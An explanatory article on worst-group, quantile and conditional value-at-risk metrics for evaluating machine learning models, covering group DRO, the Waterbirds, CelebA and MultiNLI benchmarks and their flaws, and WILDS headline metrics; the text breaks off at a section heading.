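# Worst-group, tail and quantile metrics for evaluating machine learning models

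## What an average score leaves out

Developers usually report a machine learning model's average score on a test set, a collection of items it did not see in training. A model with a high average can still fail regularly on one kind of person, or fail very badly on a few items. Researchers use worst-group, tail and quantile metrics to measure these failures. A worst-group metric gives the score on whichever listed group of people or inputs the model does worst on. Quantile and tail metrics describe the worst share of the test items, whatever group they belong to. The tail metrics come from finance, where banks use them to state how much a portfolio could lose in bad cases.

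### Per-item loss, averages and groups

All these metrics start from the per-item loss, a number that states how bad the model's output was on one test item. If $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ the correct answer and $f(x_i)$ the model's output, the loss is $\ell_i = L(y_i, f(x_i))$ for some scoring rule $L$. Under right-or-wrong scoring the loss is 0 or 1. Where the model predicts a quantity, the loss may be the squared distance from the true value. The average loss over $n$ items is

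$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i .$$

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) treats the average loss on a test set as an estimate of the loss to expect in use, provided that the test items reasonably represent the cases the model will be used on. If the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, one minus the average loss is the average accuracy, also called the micro average, which is the share of all items that the model gets right.

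A group is a subset of the test items that share an attribute, a label or both: photographs taken at night, say, or photographs of dogs taken at night. Let group $g$ hold $n_g$ items, and let $a_g$ be the model's accuracy on them. Reporting every $a_g$ separately is disaggregated evaluation. To get back to one number, an evaluator with $m$ groups that do not overlap and together cover the test set can choose among

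$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \frac{n_g}{n}\, a_g, \qquad \text{macro average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} a_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g a_g .$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines worst-group loss as the largest of the groups' expected losses. This is also the highest expected loss that could result from changing the proportions of the listed groups, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term.

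Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, 900 in a large group and 100 in a small one, and two models take the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Large group (900 items) | 96% (864 correct) | 92% (828 correct) |
| Small group (100 items) | 50% (50 correct) | 80% (80 correct) |
| Average accuracy | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Macro average | 73% | 86% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 80% |

Model A makes 50 of its 86 mistakes on one tenth of the items, and it gets half of that tenth wrong. Someone who saw only the average accuracies would miss this and pick A.

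A's lead also depends on the mix of the test set. A is 4 points better on the large group and 30 points worse on the small one, so the two models have equal average accuracy when the small group makes up 4/34 of the items, or about 11.8%. Above that share, B has the higher average. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, makes the same point about classes, the categories that a classifier has to tell apart. Accuracy estimates the chance of a correct prediction given one data set's class proportions. The macro average over classes, or macro recall, doesn't depend on those proportions. It is the accuracy that the model would have if all classes were equally large. Similarly, A's 73% is what A would score on a test set of 500 items from each group.

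### Three averaging rules, three claims

The choice of averaging rule therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Average accuracy estimates how likely the model is to get the next item right, provided that items keep arriving in the test set's proportions. The macro average measures performance across groups, with each group counting equally regardless of its size. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any listed group.

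In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review 70 works in and around research on making language models reflect the differing preferences of their users. They write that micro-averaging emphasises frequent observations, macro-averaging gives every evaluated cell equal weight, and worst-group reporting exposes concentrated failures. They call none of these universally correct and ask evaluators to choose the rule that fits the quantity they claim to measure. Evaluators often fall short of this. Opitz found that the organisers of recent shared tasks (competitions in which teams submit systems to a common test) often had no convincing argument for their metric.

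Wu and Bodhwani also describe a worse failure, in which the evaluator averages the model's answers across groups before scoring them. In their hypothetical case, two equally large groups answer a question with two options. The first option is chosen by 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other, but a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Both the people and the model average 50% over the whole population, so the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares) is zero, even though it is 0.6 within each group. Average accuracy can dilute one group's mistakes, but it cannot cancel them against another group's, because a loss is never negative.

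A weakness of the macro average is that it depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Wu and Bodhwani note that under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody's opinion has changed. The same thing happens with test items. If the evaluator cuts the large group above into eight equal parts, for instance by age band, and each part keeps the scores of the whole, the macro average becomes 90.9% for A and 90.7% for B, which puts A back in front. Worst-group accuracy stays at 50% for A and 80% for B. A finer cut can never raise worst-group accuracy, but it can lower it by isolating people for whom the model does even worse.

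### Quantiles and the average of the tail

Groups are of no help when the failures have no label. Take ten test items on which a model's losses are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 and 8. The mean is 2. To describe the bad end, choose a tail fraction $\alpha$, the share of worst items to look at, here 20%. The quantile, which finance papers call value-at-risk or VaR, is the smallest loss that at least the remaining share of items does not exceed:

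$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \min\Big\{t : \frac{\#\{i : \ell_i \le t\}}{n} \ge 1-\alpha\Big\}.$$

Eight of the ten losses are 2 or less, so the 80% quantile is 2. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$. With the losses in order from worst to best, $\ell_{(1)} \ge \ell_{(2)} \ge \dots$, and $w = \alpha n$ a whole number,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=1}^{w} \ell_{(k)} .$$

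The worst two losses are 8 and 6, so the CVaR of the worst 20% is 7. (Many finance papers state the share that is left over instead, and speak of the 95% level where the tail is the worst 5%.)

A second model has a loss of 2.1 on every item, so its mean, 80% quantile and CVaR are all 2.1. The first model is slightly better on the mean and the quantile (both 2) but much worse on CVaR (7). The quantile misses this difference in the tail because it marks where the tail begins and doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond that point are. If the first model's two worst losses were 60 and 80 instead of 6 and 8, its 80% quantile would still be 2, but its CVaR would be 70.

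Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain that the quantile is the smallest loss among the worst cases, while expected shortfall, their name for CVaR, is the average loss over those same cases. They think the average is a much more natural thing to ask about. They also object that the quantile is not sub-additive, meaning that the risk of a whole can exceed the sum of the risks of its parts. This can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a translation system drops a negation on 4% of items and invents a name on a different 4%, and each failure has a loss of 10. Measured separately, each kind of failure has a 95% quantile of 0, because 96% of items are free of it. Together they affect 8% of items, and the quantile is 10. The CVaR of the worst 5% is 8 for each kind and 10 for both together, so each kind of failure shows up even when measured separately.

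Tied losses need some care, and test sets are full of them. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile. For the ten losses above that gives (2 + 2 + 6 + 8)/4 = 4.5 and not 7, because the two items at exactly 2 slip into the tail and make it 40% of the data. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, settle the definition for such cases by splitting the tied items, so that the tail always holds exactly the stated share. The worst 25% of ten items is the 8, the 6 and half of one 2, with an average of (8 + 6 + 1)/2.5 = 6. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) restates a formula from the same two researchers that gets this right without any sorting:

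$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t \Big\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - t)_+ \Big\},$$

where $(\ell_i - t)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds $t$, or zero if it does not. With $\alpha$ = 20% and $t$ = 2, the excesses are 4 and 6. Their sum over ten items is 1 per item, dividing by 0.2 gives 5, and adding $t$ gives 7. The formula is convenient for training as well as testing, because a computer can minimise over $t$ and over the model's parameters together.

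Rockafellar and Uryasev also criticise the quantile because it can jump when the chosen level changes slightly. In the example, moving from the 80% to the 81% level raises the quantile from 2 to 6 but the CVaR only from 7 to about 7.05. The CVaR becomes the ordinary mean as the tail fraction $\alpha$ grows to 100%, and the single worst loss as $\alpha$ shrinks. The mathematics does not determine which $\alpha$ to use. Spectral risk measures generalise the CVaR to a weighted average of all losses in which a larger loss never gets less weight than a smaller one.

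### Which group, or which items

"Which known group does worst?" and "how bad are the worst items, whoever they are?" are separate questions, and they call for different data.

To measure performance by group, the evaluator needs a list of groups and a group label on every test item. Sagawa and colleagues built their list from prior knowledge of which misleading cues a model was likely to pick up. A group that nobody listed does not appear in the results, however badly the model performs on it. Right-or-wrong scoring is enough for this purpose, because averaging the scores within a group gives a rate.

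A tail measure needs no group labels or list of groups, but it does need a graded loss. If every loss is 0 or 1, the CVaR of the worst fraction $\alpha$ is the error rate divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Models A and B in the first example have error rates of 8.6% and 9.2%, so their CVaRs for the worst 20% are 43% and 46%. The models rank as they do on average accuracy, because both error rates are divided by the same number. For the worst 5%, both CVaRs are 100%, since each model gets more than 5% of the examples wrong. A tail measure therefore adds nothing to right-or-wrong scores unless the evaluator grades errors by severity or scores larger units, such as all the questions that one person asked.

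A bad tail score doesn't show which items are in the tail. They may be people from one district, unrelated hard cases, or test items with a wrong answer key. A model can also do badly on a group whose items never reach the tail. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 items, 100 belong to a group and have a loss of 3 each, 50 scattered items outside the group have a loss of 10 each, and the rest have no loss. The CVaR of the worst 5% is 10, and it would still be 10 if the whole group's loss fell to zero.

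### When the average is the right summary

The average is still the right summary if the test data has the same mix of cases as the data the model is used on, all errors are equally serious, and one party bears all the consequences.

In *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, a classic paper on data where one class far outnumbers another, Provost observed that most learning algorithms rest on two assumptions: accuracy is the goal, and the data in use will resemble the training data. If 99% of the items belong to one class, a program that always predicts that class scores 99%, and under those assumptions it is doing the right thing. If the result seems absurd, one of the assumptions is false. Either the rare class is more common in use than in training, or missing it is worse than a false alarm.

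An average can still be used when mistakes have unequal costs. Provost advises calculating with the true costs and proportions where they are known, and an evaluator can do this by writing the costs into the loss. In the first example, A makes 36 fewer mistakes than B on the large group and 30 more on the small one, so B has the lower average cost once a mistake on the small group costs more than 1.2 times as much as one on the large group. But people seldom know the costs that exactly, and here a fairly small difference in them changes which model has the lower average cost.

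The condition that one party bears all the errors has less to do with statistics. If a company absorbs every loss over many thousands of items, its total loss is the average loss times the number of items. It should therefore choose the uneven model in the second example, which loses 0.1 less per item. If the ten losses fall on ten different people, some of them benefit from that choice while another bears the loss of 8. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which deals with decisions among parties who want different things, notes that the arithmetic mean gives identical scores to balanced and unbalanced outcomes with the same total. The minimum, which worst-group accuracy uses, has the opposite defect because it may not change when someone other than the worst-off party gains. A model with 50% accuracy on the small group has a worst-group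 accuracy of 50% whether it scores 60% or 96% on the large one.

Reweighting the average does not fix it either, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves. Suppose the most important dimension has a weight $w$ below 1. One system scores 0 on that dimension and 1 on everything else, for a total of $1-w$. Another scores $b$ on everything, where $0 < b < 1-w$, so its total is lower even though the first system fails completely on the most important dimension. Such a $b$ exists for any $w$ below 1. The macro average has the same problem, since a model with 100% on one group and 0% on another averages 50% and ranks above a model with 45% on both.

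The paper proposes that evaluators first check whether a system meets the requirement and then rank only the systems that pass. It does not conclude that composite scores are useless. With a floor of 60% for every group, model A drops out of the first example. A third model with 95% on the large group and 70% on the small one would pass and rank above B on average accuracy (92.5% against 90.8%), although B has the higher worst-group accuracy. A floor of 75% would exclude this third model, so choosing the floor means deciding how low a worst-group score to accept in exchange for a higher average.

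## Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI: measuring the worst group

Much of the current practice of reporting worst-group accuracy goes back to experiments that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. In each of their three data sets, a misleading cue agrees with the correct label on most training items. A model that relies on the cue scores well on average but badly on items where the cue and label disagree.

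### Building the groups

For each data set, the researchers treated the misleading cue as an attribute $a$ and defined one group for each combination of values of $a$ and the label $y$.

They made the first data set, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The photographs came from a collection that records each bird's species and outline. Seabirds and waterfowl count as "waterbirds" and all other species as "landbirds". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The smallest of the four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

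CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Here the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the attribute is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who produced such data used negations unusually often when they wrote contradictions, so the attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two attribute values give six groups. The smallest contains the pairs whose second sentence has a negation and follows from the first, 1,521 of 206,175 training items. Online leaderboards report scores on the official test set but no accuracy by group, so the researchers pooled the public data and made their own split. They kept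 30% for testing so that the rare groups would have enough items.

### High averages and poor worst groups

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks on each task, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. With ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM, which minimizes the average loss on the training data), average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. The CelebA task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been more accurate on its worst group. That group, blond men, is such a small share of the images that a model could get every one of them wrong and lose less than one point of average accuracy.

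The networks fit the small groups in the training data but generalized poorly to new examples from them. Worst-group training accuracy was at least 99.9% on all three data sets. On CelebA, the networks classified nearly every blond man in the training set correctly but often misclassified blond men in the test set. Test accuracy on CelebA was about 5 points lower than training accuracy on average and almost 59 points lower for the worst group.

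An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, generated 1,000 training points. Each point has one feature that reflects the label, one misleading feature that agrees with the label 90% of the time and varies on a larger scale, and many features that are pure noise. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the misleading feature, because features with a large spread need only small weights. That leaves about 10% of the points on the wrong side, and the classifier fits those using their noise values, which is always possible with enough noise features. New points have different noise, so the classifier relies on the misleading feature and gets the minority wrong. A large image network has enough capacity to do something similar with 56 waterbirds.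 Holstege and colleagues found that whitening, a rescaling that gives all directions in the data the same spread, brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% as long as there were fewer noise features than training points.

### Deriving group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues then trained models for the worst group directly. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, starts from a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of test populations that the model might face, and looks for the model whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

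$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta)],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell(\theta)$ for its per-item loss.

Everything depends on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. One could admit every population within some statistical distance of the training data, but a set that broad also contains implausible populations, and a model trained against them becomes too pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues admitted only mixtures of the listed groups. If $P_g$ is the population of group $g$, then

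$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the expected loss on group $g$. The expected loss on a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. Such an average cannot exceed its largest term, and it reaches that term when the worst group has all the weight. The worst case over infinitely many mixtures is therefore the worst-group loss, the largest of $m$ numbers:

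$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta)] = \max_{g} L_g(\theta).$$

Training uses the average loss on the training items of group $g$ to estimate $L_g$. The derivation assumes that the distribution of items within each group is the same in training and in use, and that only the proportions of the groups change.

The algorithm keeps one weight per group. At each step it multiplies the current group's weight by a factor that grows with that group's loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups on which the model does badly therefore count for more and more. This adds less than 5% to the running time. The training data need group labels, but the finished model does not take them as input.

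### Why it fails without regularization

In the first round of experiments, group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. Only Waterbirds improved noticeably, to 76.9%. Group DRO helped little because a network with enough parameters can bring the loss on every training item close to zero. The average loss and the largest group loss are then both close to zero, so a model that is nearly optimal for one objective is nearly optimal for the other, and raising a group's weight has little effect.

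The remedy was regularization, meaning any measure that keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tried early stopping, training the image networks for one pass through the data instead of 300 (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA), and BERT for three passes instead of 20. The table gives average and worst-group test accuracy for each case.

| Training | Waterbirds: average / worst | CelebA: average / worst | MultiNLI: average / worst |
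|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, full length | 97.3% / 60.0% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 82.5% / 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full length | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 93.8% / 6.7% | 94.6% / 25.0% | 82.8% / 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% / 86.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

When a model cannot fit all of its training data, the training objective determines which groups it fits poorly. ERM fits the small groups poorly because they barely affect the average loss, while group DRO gives up some accuracy on the large groups. After one epoch on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on the training data was 7.1% with ERM and 74.2% with group DRO. Early stopping alone does not help the worst group, and on Waterbirds and CelebA it greatly lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy.

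Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1 to 3 points compared with ERM when both are stopped early. Compared with ERM trained to full length, which a developer who cared only about the average would probably use, group DRO lowers average accuracy by 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI. It raises worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and 12 points, respectively.

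A strong penalty on large parameter values worked about as well as early stopping on the image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI. With the penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group still had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, against 1.0 for the largest group. The researchers therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune, which increases the loss more for smaller groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

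A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often during training, which amounts to training for the macro average. After a search over training settings for each method, equal sampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, against 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling gives every group the same weight even though some are harder to fit, while group DRO shifts weight to the groups with high loss.

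Group DRO can help even when the list of groups is imperfect. In another test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it was given gender and 37.8% for ERM.

### What "average" means on Waterbirds

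The average for Waterbirds in these results is not the share of test images that the model gets right. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and its mix of groups differs from that of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues placed half of the test waterbirds and half of the test landbirds on land, and the rest on water. With the training mix, only 5% of the waterbirds would have been on land, too few to estimate accuracy on that group reliably.

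The reported average for Waterbirds is the accuracy within each group, weighted by the group's share of the training set. The 5% rule and the 56 waterbirds on land imply weights of roughly 73% for landbirds on land, 22% for waterbirds on water, 4% for landbirds on water and 1% for waterbirds on land. This average estimates accuracy on new images with the same group proportions as the training set, which makes it comparable with the averages for the other two data sets.

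The weighting of the groups can determine which model looks better. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports per-group accuracy for two Waterbirds classifiers. One comes from ordinary training and uses the background as a shortcut. The other comes from JTT, which trains a second time with extra emphasis on the items that a first model got wrong.

| Group | Shortcut classifier (ERM) | Robust classifier (JTT) |
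|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 76.1% | 86.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 76.8% | 87.6% |

With the training weights, the shortcut classifier averages about 96.3% and the robust one about 93.2%. Chen and colleagues report 97.5% and 94.9%. If every test image counts equally, the robust classifier scores higher, between 89.9% and 91.5%, while the shortcut classifier scores between 86.4% and 88.0%, depending on the share of waterbirds. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) still use the training weights in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. Waterbirds averages from different papers are comparable only if the papers weight the groups the same way.

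### Should a model give up a useful shortcut?

Chen and colleagues use these figures to argue that researchers are too quick to discard shortcuts. The background carries information about the bird, and it helps most when the bird is hard to make out. In the table, dropping the shortcut lowers accuracy by almost 4 points on each of the two large groups and raises it by almost 11 on each of the two small ones. At the training proportions, where only 5% of the images have a mismatched background, the robust classifier makes about 3 more mistakes per 100 images. It would break even only if about 26% of the images were mismatched. On this view, selecting models by worst-group accuracy makes the product worse for most of its users.

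The arithmetic is right for a fixed mix of groups, but developers often do not know what mix a model will encounter in use, and the mix may vary by place. A birdwatching app that sells well in a region where gulls nest inland could pass the 26% threshold without anyone noticing. The sum is also an average, so it can hide high error rates for some people.

Chen and colleagues propose running both a shortcut classifier and a robust one, and using whichever is more confident on average, after calibration, for each cluster of similar inputs. This needs no group labels. They tested the method on Waterbirds mixtures with 0% to 100% majority-group images, and on each group separately. Its average accuracy over these test sets was 91.7%, compared with 87.2% for the shortcut classifier and 90.7% for the robust one. On MultiNLI, the gain over ordinary training was at most 0.6 points, because clustering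 did not sort the sentence pairs into their groups. The method also doesn't help if the classifiers all make the same mistakes.

They add that it should not be used where the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race, gender or age. This rules out CelebA, although it is one of their four test cases and the one with the largest gain over ordinary training. High accuracy on everyone else is a weak defense of a classifier that labels blond men as dark-haired because they are men.

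The objection therefore carries different weight on different data sets, and the word "spurious" tends to hide this. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, would hold on new data, would be used by a person, and would cause harm if used. A correlation can be useful without being causal. In Bell and Wang's example, tides help to predict how bright the night is because both depend on the moon. Habitat, the shortcut in Waterbirds, would pass several of the four tests, since people also use it to identify birds. Using gender to predict hair colour, as in CelebA, fails the test of harm. The negation cue in MultiNLI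 is an accident of how crowd workers wrote sentences, and there is little reason to expect it to hold in other text. The case for keeping a shortcut is strongest on Waterbirds, and only as long as the mix of backgrounds stays close to that of the training set.

### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

The three data sets remain standard tests, and Holstege and colleagues used all of them in September 2026. Researchers have found faults in them, most of all in Waterbirds.

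In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that Waterbirds labelled some landbird species as waterbirds, and that some background pictures already contained birds, so an image labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird. After they corrected the labels and removed the images with extra birds, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with the 60% reported by Sagawa and colleagues. Chen and colleagues obtained 76.1% with ordinary training on the uncorrected data, so training settings alone can change this number a great deal, and label errors need not explain the whole difference. On the corrected data, group DRO reached 89.3%, which is 8.5 points ahead of ordinary training, compared with 26 points in the original experiments with early stopping.

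*Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) reports images with a "water" background label that mainly show vegetation or sand, so the group labels contain errors as well as the bird labels. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) uses a regenerated version of the whole data set that leaves out backgrounds with birds in them. Several versions of Waterbirds are therefore in circulation, and scores on them are not directly comparable.

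Jo and colleagues question the assumption, used to derive group DRO, that each group looks the same in use as in training. A group of 56 images can hardly represent all waterbirds on land. To test the effect of such a mismatch, the researchers rearranged the data so that the smallest group changed between training and test. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the usual split. Three other methods that use group labels scored between 50.3% and 60.6%. The researchers' own method, which also allows for changes within each group and allows for larger changes in smaller groups, reached 72.1%. The change in CelebA is more abrupt than most real ones, so the size of the drop is best read as the result of a stress test. It does show that a high worst-group score may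 not hold when the examples within a group change.

On Waterbirds, Jo and colleagues limited the waterbirds on land to waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.7%, although this shift should have made the task harder. They traced the rise to three mislabelled species. With corrected labels, the unchanged data set gives 94.1%, so the shift lowers worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points, a drop the label errors had hidden.

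MultiNLI has a different weakness, which is that a method's success on it gives little indication of how the method will do elsewhere. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) measured how much of a data set's difficulty comes from the misleading cue. They trained one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, then compared the probabilities the two gave to the correct labels in the worst test group. Their score is the logarithm of the second model's probability divided by the first's, so a high value means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. CelebA scored 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32 and MultiNLI −0.15, so on MultiNLI the reweighted model did slightly worse. This agrees with the failure of equal sampling there in the 2019 experiments. MultiNLI also failed their test of whether data sets of similar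 difficulty rank training methods similarly. Its worst group is still a real weak spot, since group DRO improved it by 12 points.

Waterbirds is least suited to evaluating models that weren't trained on it, because its design relies on a skewed training set to teach the shortcut. *SpurLens* (2025) tested models of this kind, asking several multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, whether a picture contained a waterbird. All of them did worse when the background cue was missing. The paper interprets this as a sign of remaining spurious correlations, but warns that the models may err because cut-out birds on pasted backgrounds look unlike ordinary photographs.

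## WILDS and SubpopBench: choosing a headline metric

Sagawa and colleagues built all three of their data sets by crossing a misleading cue with a label, so worst-group accuracy suited each of them. A benchmark suite, a collection of data sets for comparing methods, covers more varied problems, and its designers have to decide which metric to put first. WILDS uses a separate headline metric for each data set. SubpopBench compares methods mainly by worst-group accuracy and then examines what that metric leaves out.

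### A metric for each data set

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten data sets for *WILDS* in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in practice, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras or tissue slides from another hospital. They chose the metrics with specialists in each field. For five of the data sets, the headline metric is an average. The animal species data set uses a macro average because rare and endangered animals are the most important to monitor accurately. For the other five, the headline metric covers only part of the test set. The table compares these five scores with the overall scores for models that the researchers trained in the ordinary way.

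| Task | Headline metric | Overall score | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Accuracy on the worst of 16 groups | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Star ratings from product reviews | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Wealth from satellite images | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.78 | 0.45 |
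| Code completion | Accuracy on class and method names | 69.6% | 67.9% |

In the land-use task, a model trained on images taken before 2013 sorts images from 2016 onwards into 62 categories of building or land. Koh and colleagues want a model that works equally well everywhere, not only in regions with plenty of data. Accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and between 55.4% and 59.1% in the other four regions.

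On test images from the training years, however, accuracy in Africa was 69.1%, higher than in Asia, Europe or the Americas. The worst region scored 58.3%, barely below the average of 59.7%, so an evaluation on older images would have shown almost no regional gap. To check whether the newer images were simply harder, the researchers trained another model on the same number of images, half of them from the later years. Its worst-region accuracy was 48.6%, so about 16 points of the shortfall come from the change over time. A small number of training images doesn't explain the result either, because Oceania also has few and had the highest accuracy of the five regions.

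For online comments, the groups depend on which people a comment mentions, not on who wrote it. Each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) has one group of toxic comments and one of harmless comments. Without the split by label, a model could be equally accurate for two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. One group DRO model let through 92.6% of harmless comments that mention Christians but only 72.2% of those that mention Black people. It caught 69.2% and 79.6% of the toxic comments, respectively.

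Koh and colleagues also adapted the dataset to the metric. They tripled the original test set, merged small identity categories into larger ones and dropped the mental illness category, so that each of the 16 groups has at least 500 test comments. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group. Koh and colleagues note that the metric treats a wrongly flagged comment and a missed toxic one as equally bad, and that equal accuracy across identities need not mean equal treatment, since the labels for some groups may be noisier than for others.

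The wealth task shows a problem that accuracy does not have. An average accuracy always lies between the accuracies of the groups that make it up, but a correlation over pooled data can be higher than the correlation within every group. Here it was 0.78 overall, 0.59 among urban places and 0.46 among rural ones. Towns are richer than villages, so a model gets much of its overall correlation just from telling them apart. (The headline is 0.45 and not 0.46 because the researchers took the lower figure separately in each of five splits of the countries.)

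The headline metric for code completion is accuracy on class and method names, a group that matters to users whether or not it is the worst. Developers mostly use completion for these names, while an average over all tokens (the units into which a program splits code) gives much of its weight to easy ones such as punctuation. The two scores in the table are close, but accuracy on new repositories was 7.5 points lower on class and method names, compared with 4.9 points lower over all tokens.

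### A percentile over reviewers

In the product review task, each reviewer is a group. The test set has 1,334 reviewers who do not appear in the training data, with 75 reviews each. Accuracy per reviewer ranged from 12% to 100%. The headline metric is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so accuracy is at least that high for about nine in ten reviewers.

Koh and colleagues took this from federated learning, a way of training one model across many users' devices without collecting their data in one place. Researchers in that field report accuracy at several percentiles to encourage good performance on many devices. WILDS does not explicitly argue against using the minimum, but its figures give two reasons to avoid it.

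The lowest reviewer accuracy depends partly on chance. Suppose the model had a true accuracy of 71.9% for every reviewer. With 75 reviews per person, the measured accuracies would still vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the lowest of 1,334 would be around 54%. Adding reviewers to the test set would also tend to lower the minimum, even with the same model, whereas the 10th percentile would settle at a fixed value.

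The other problem is that a minimum would let one person's score determine the result for the whole benchmark. For the reviewer at 12%, 9 of 75 predictions were correct. Koh and colleagues note that some people may write reviews that say little about the rating they gave, and no model could do well on those. Worst-region and worst-group accuracy are less affected by both problems because they take the minimum over a few large groups.

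Chance still affects the 10th percentile. The researchers calculate that the 10th percentile would be 65.4% if all reviewers were equally easy for the model. Chance therefore accounts for about 6.5 of the 18.1 points between average accuracy and the headline metric, and real differences between reviewers account for the other 11.6. Like any quantile, the headline metric would also stay the same if accuracy fell to zero for the roughly 133 reviewers below it.

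Koh and colleagues tested group DRO and two other methods designed for such shifts on these data sets. Among the five tasks in the table, the methods improved the headline metric only for comments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often did almost as well, at 69.2%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.2% to 89.8%. WILDS 2.0 later added unlabelled data to eight of the data sets but kept the labelled data and the metrics, so older scores remain comparable.

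### Four kinds of shift

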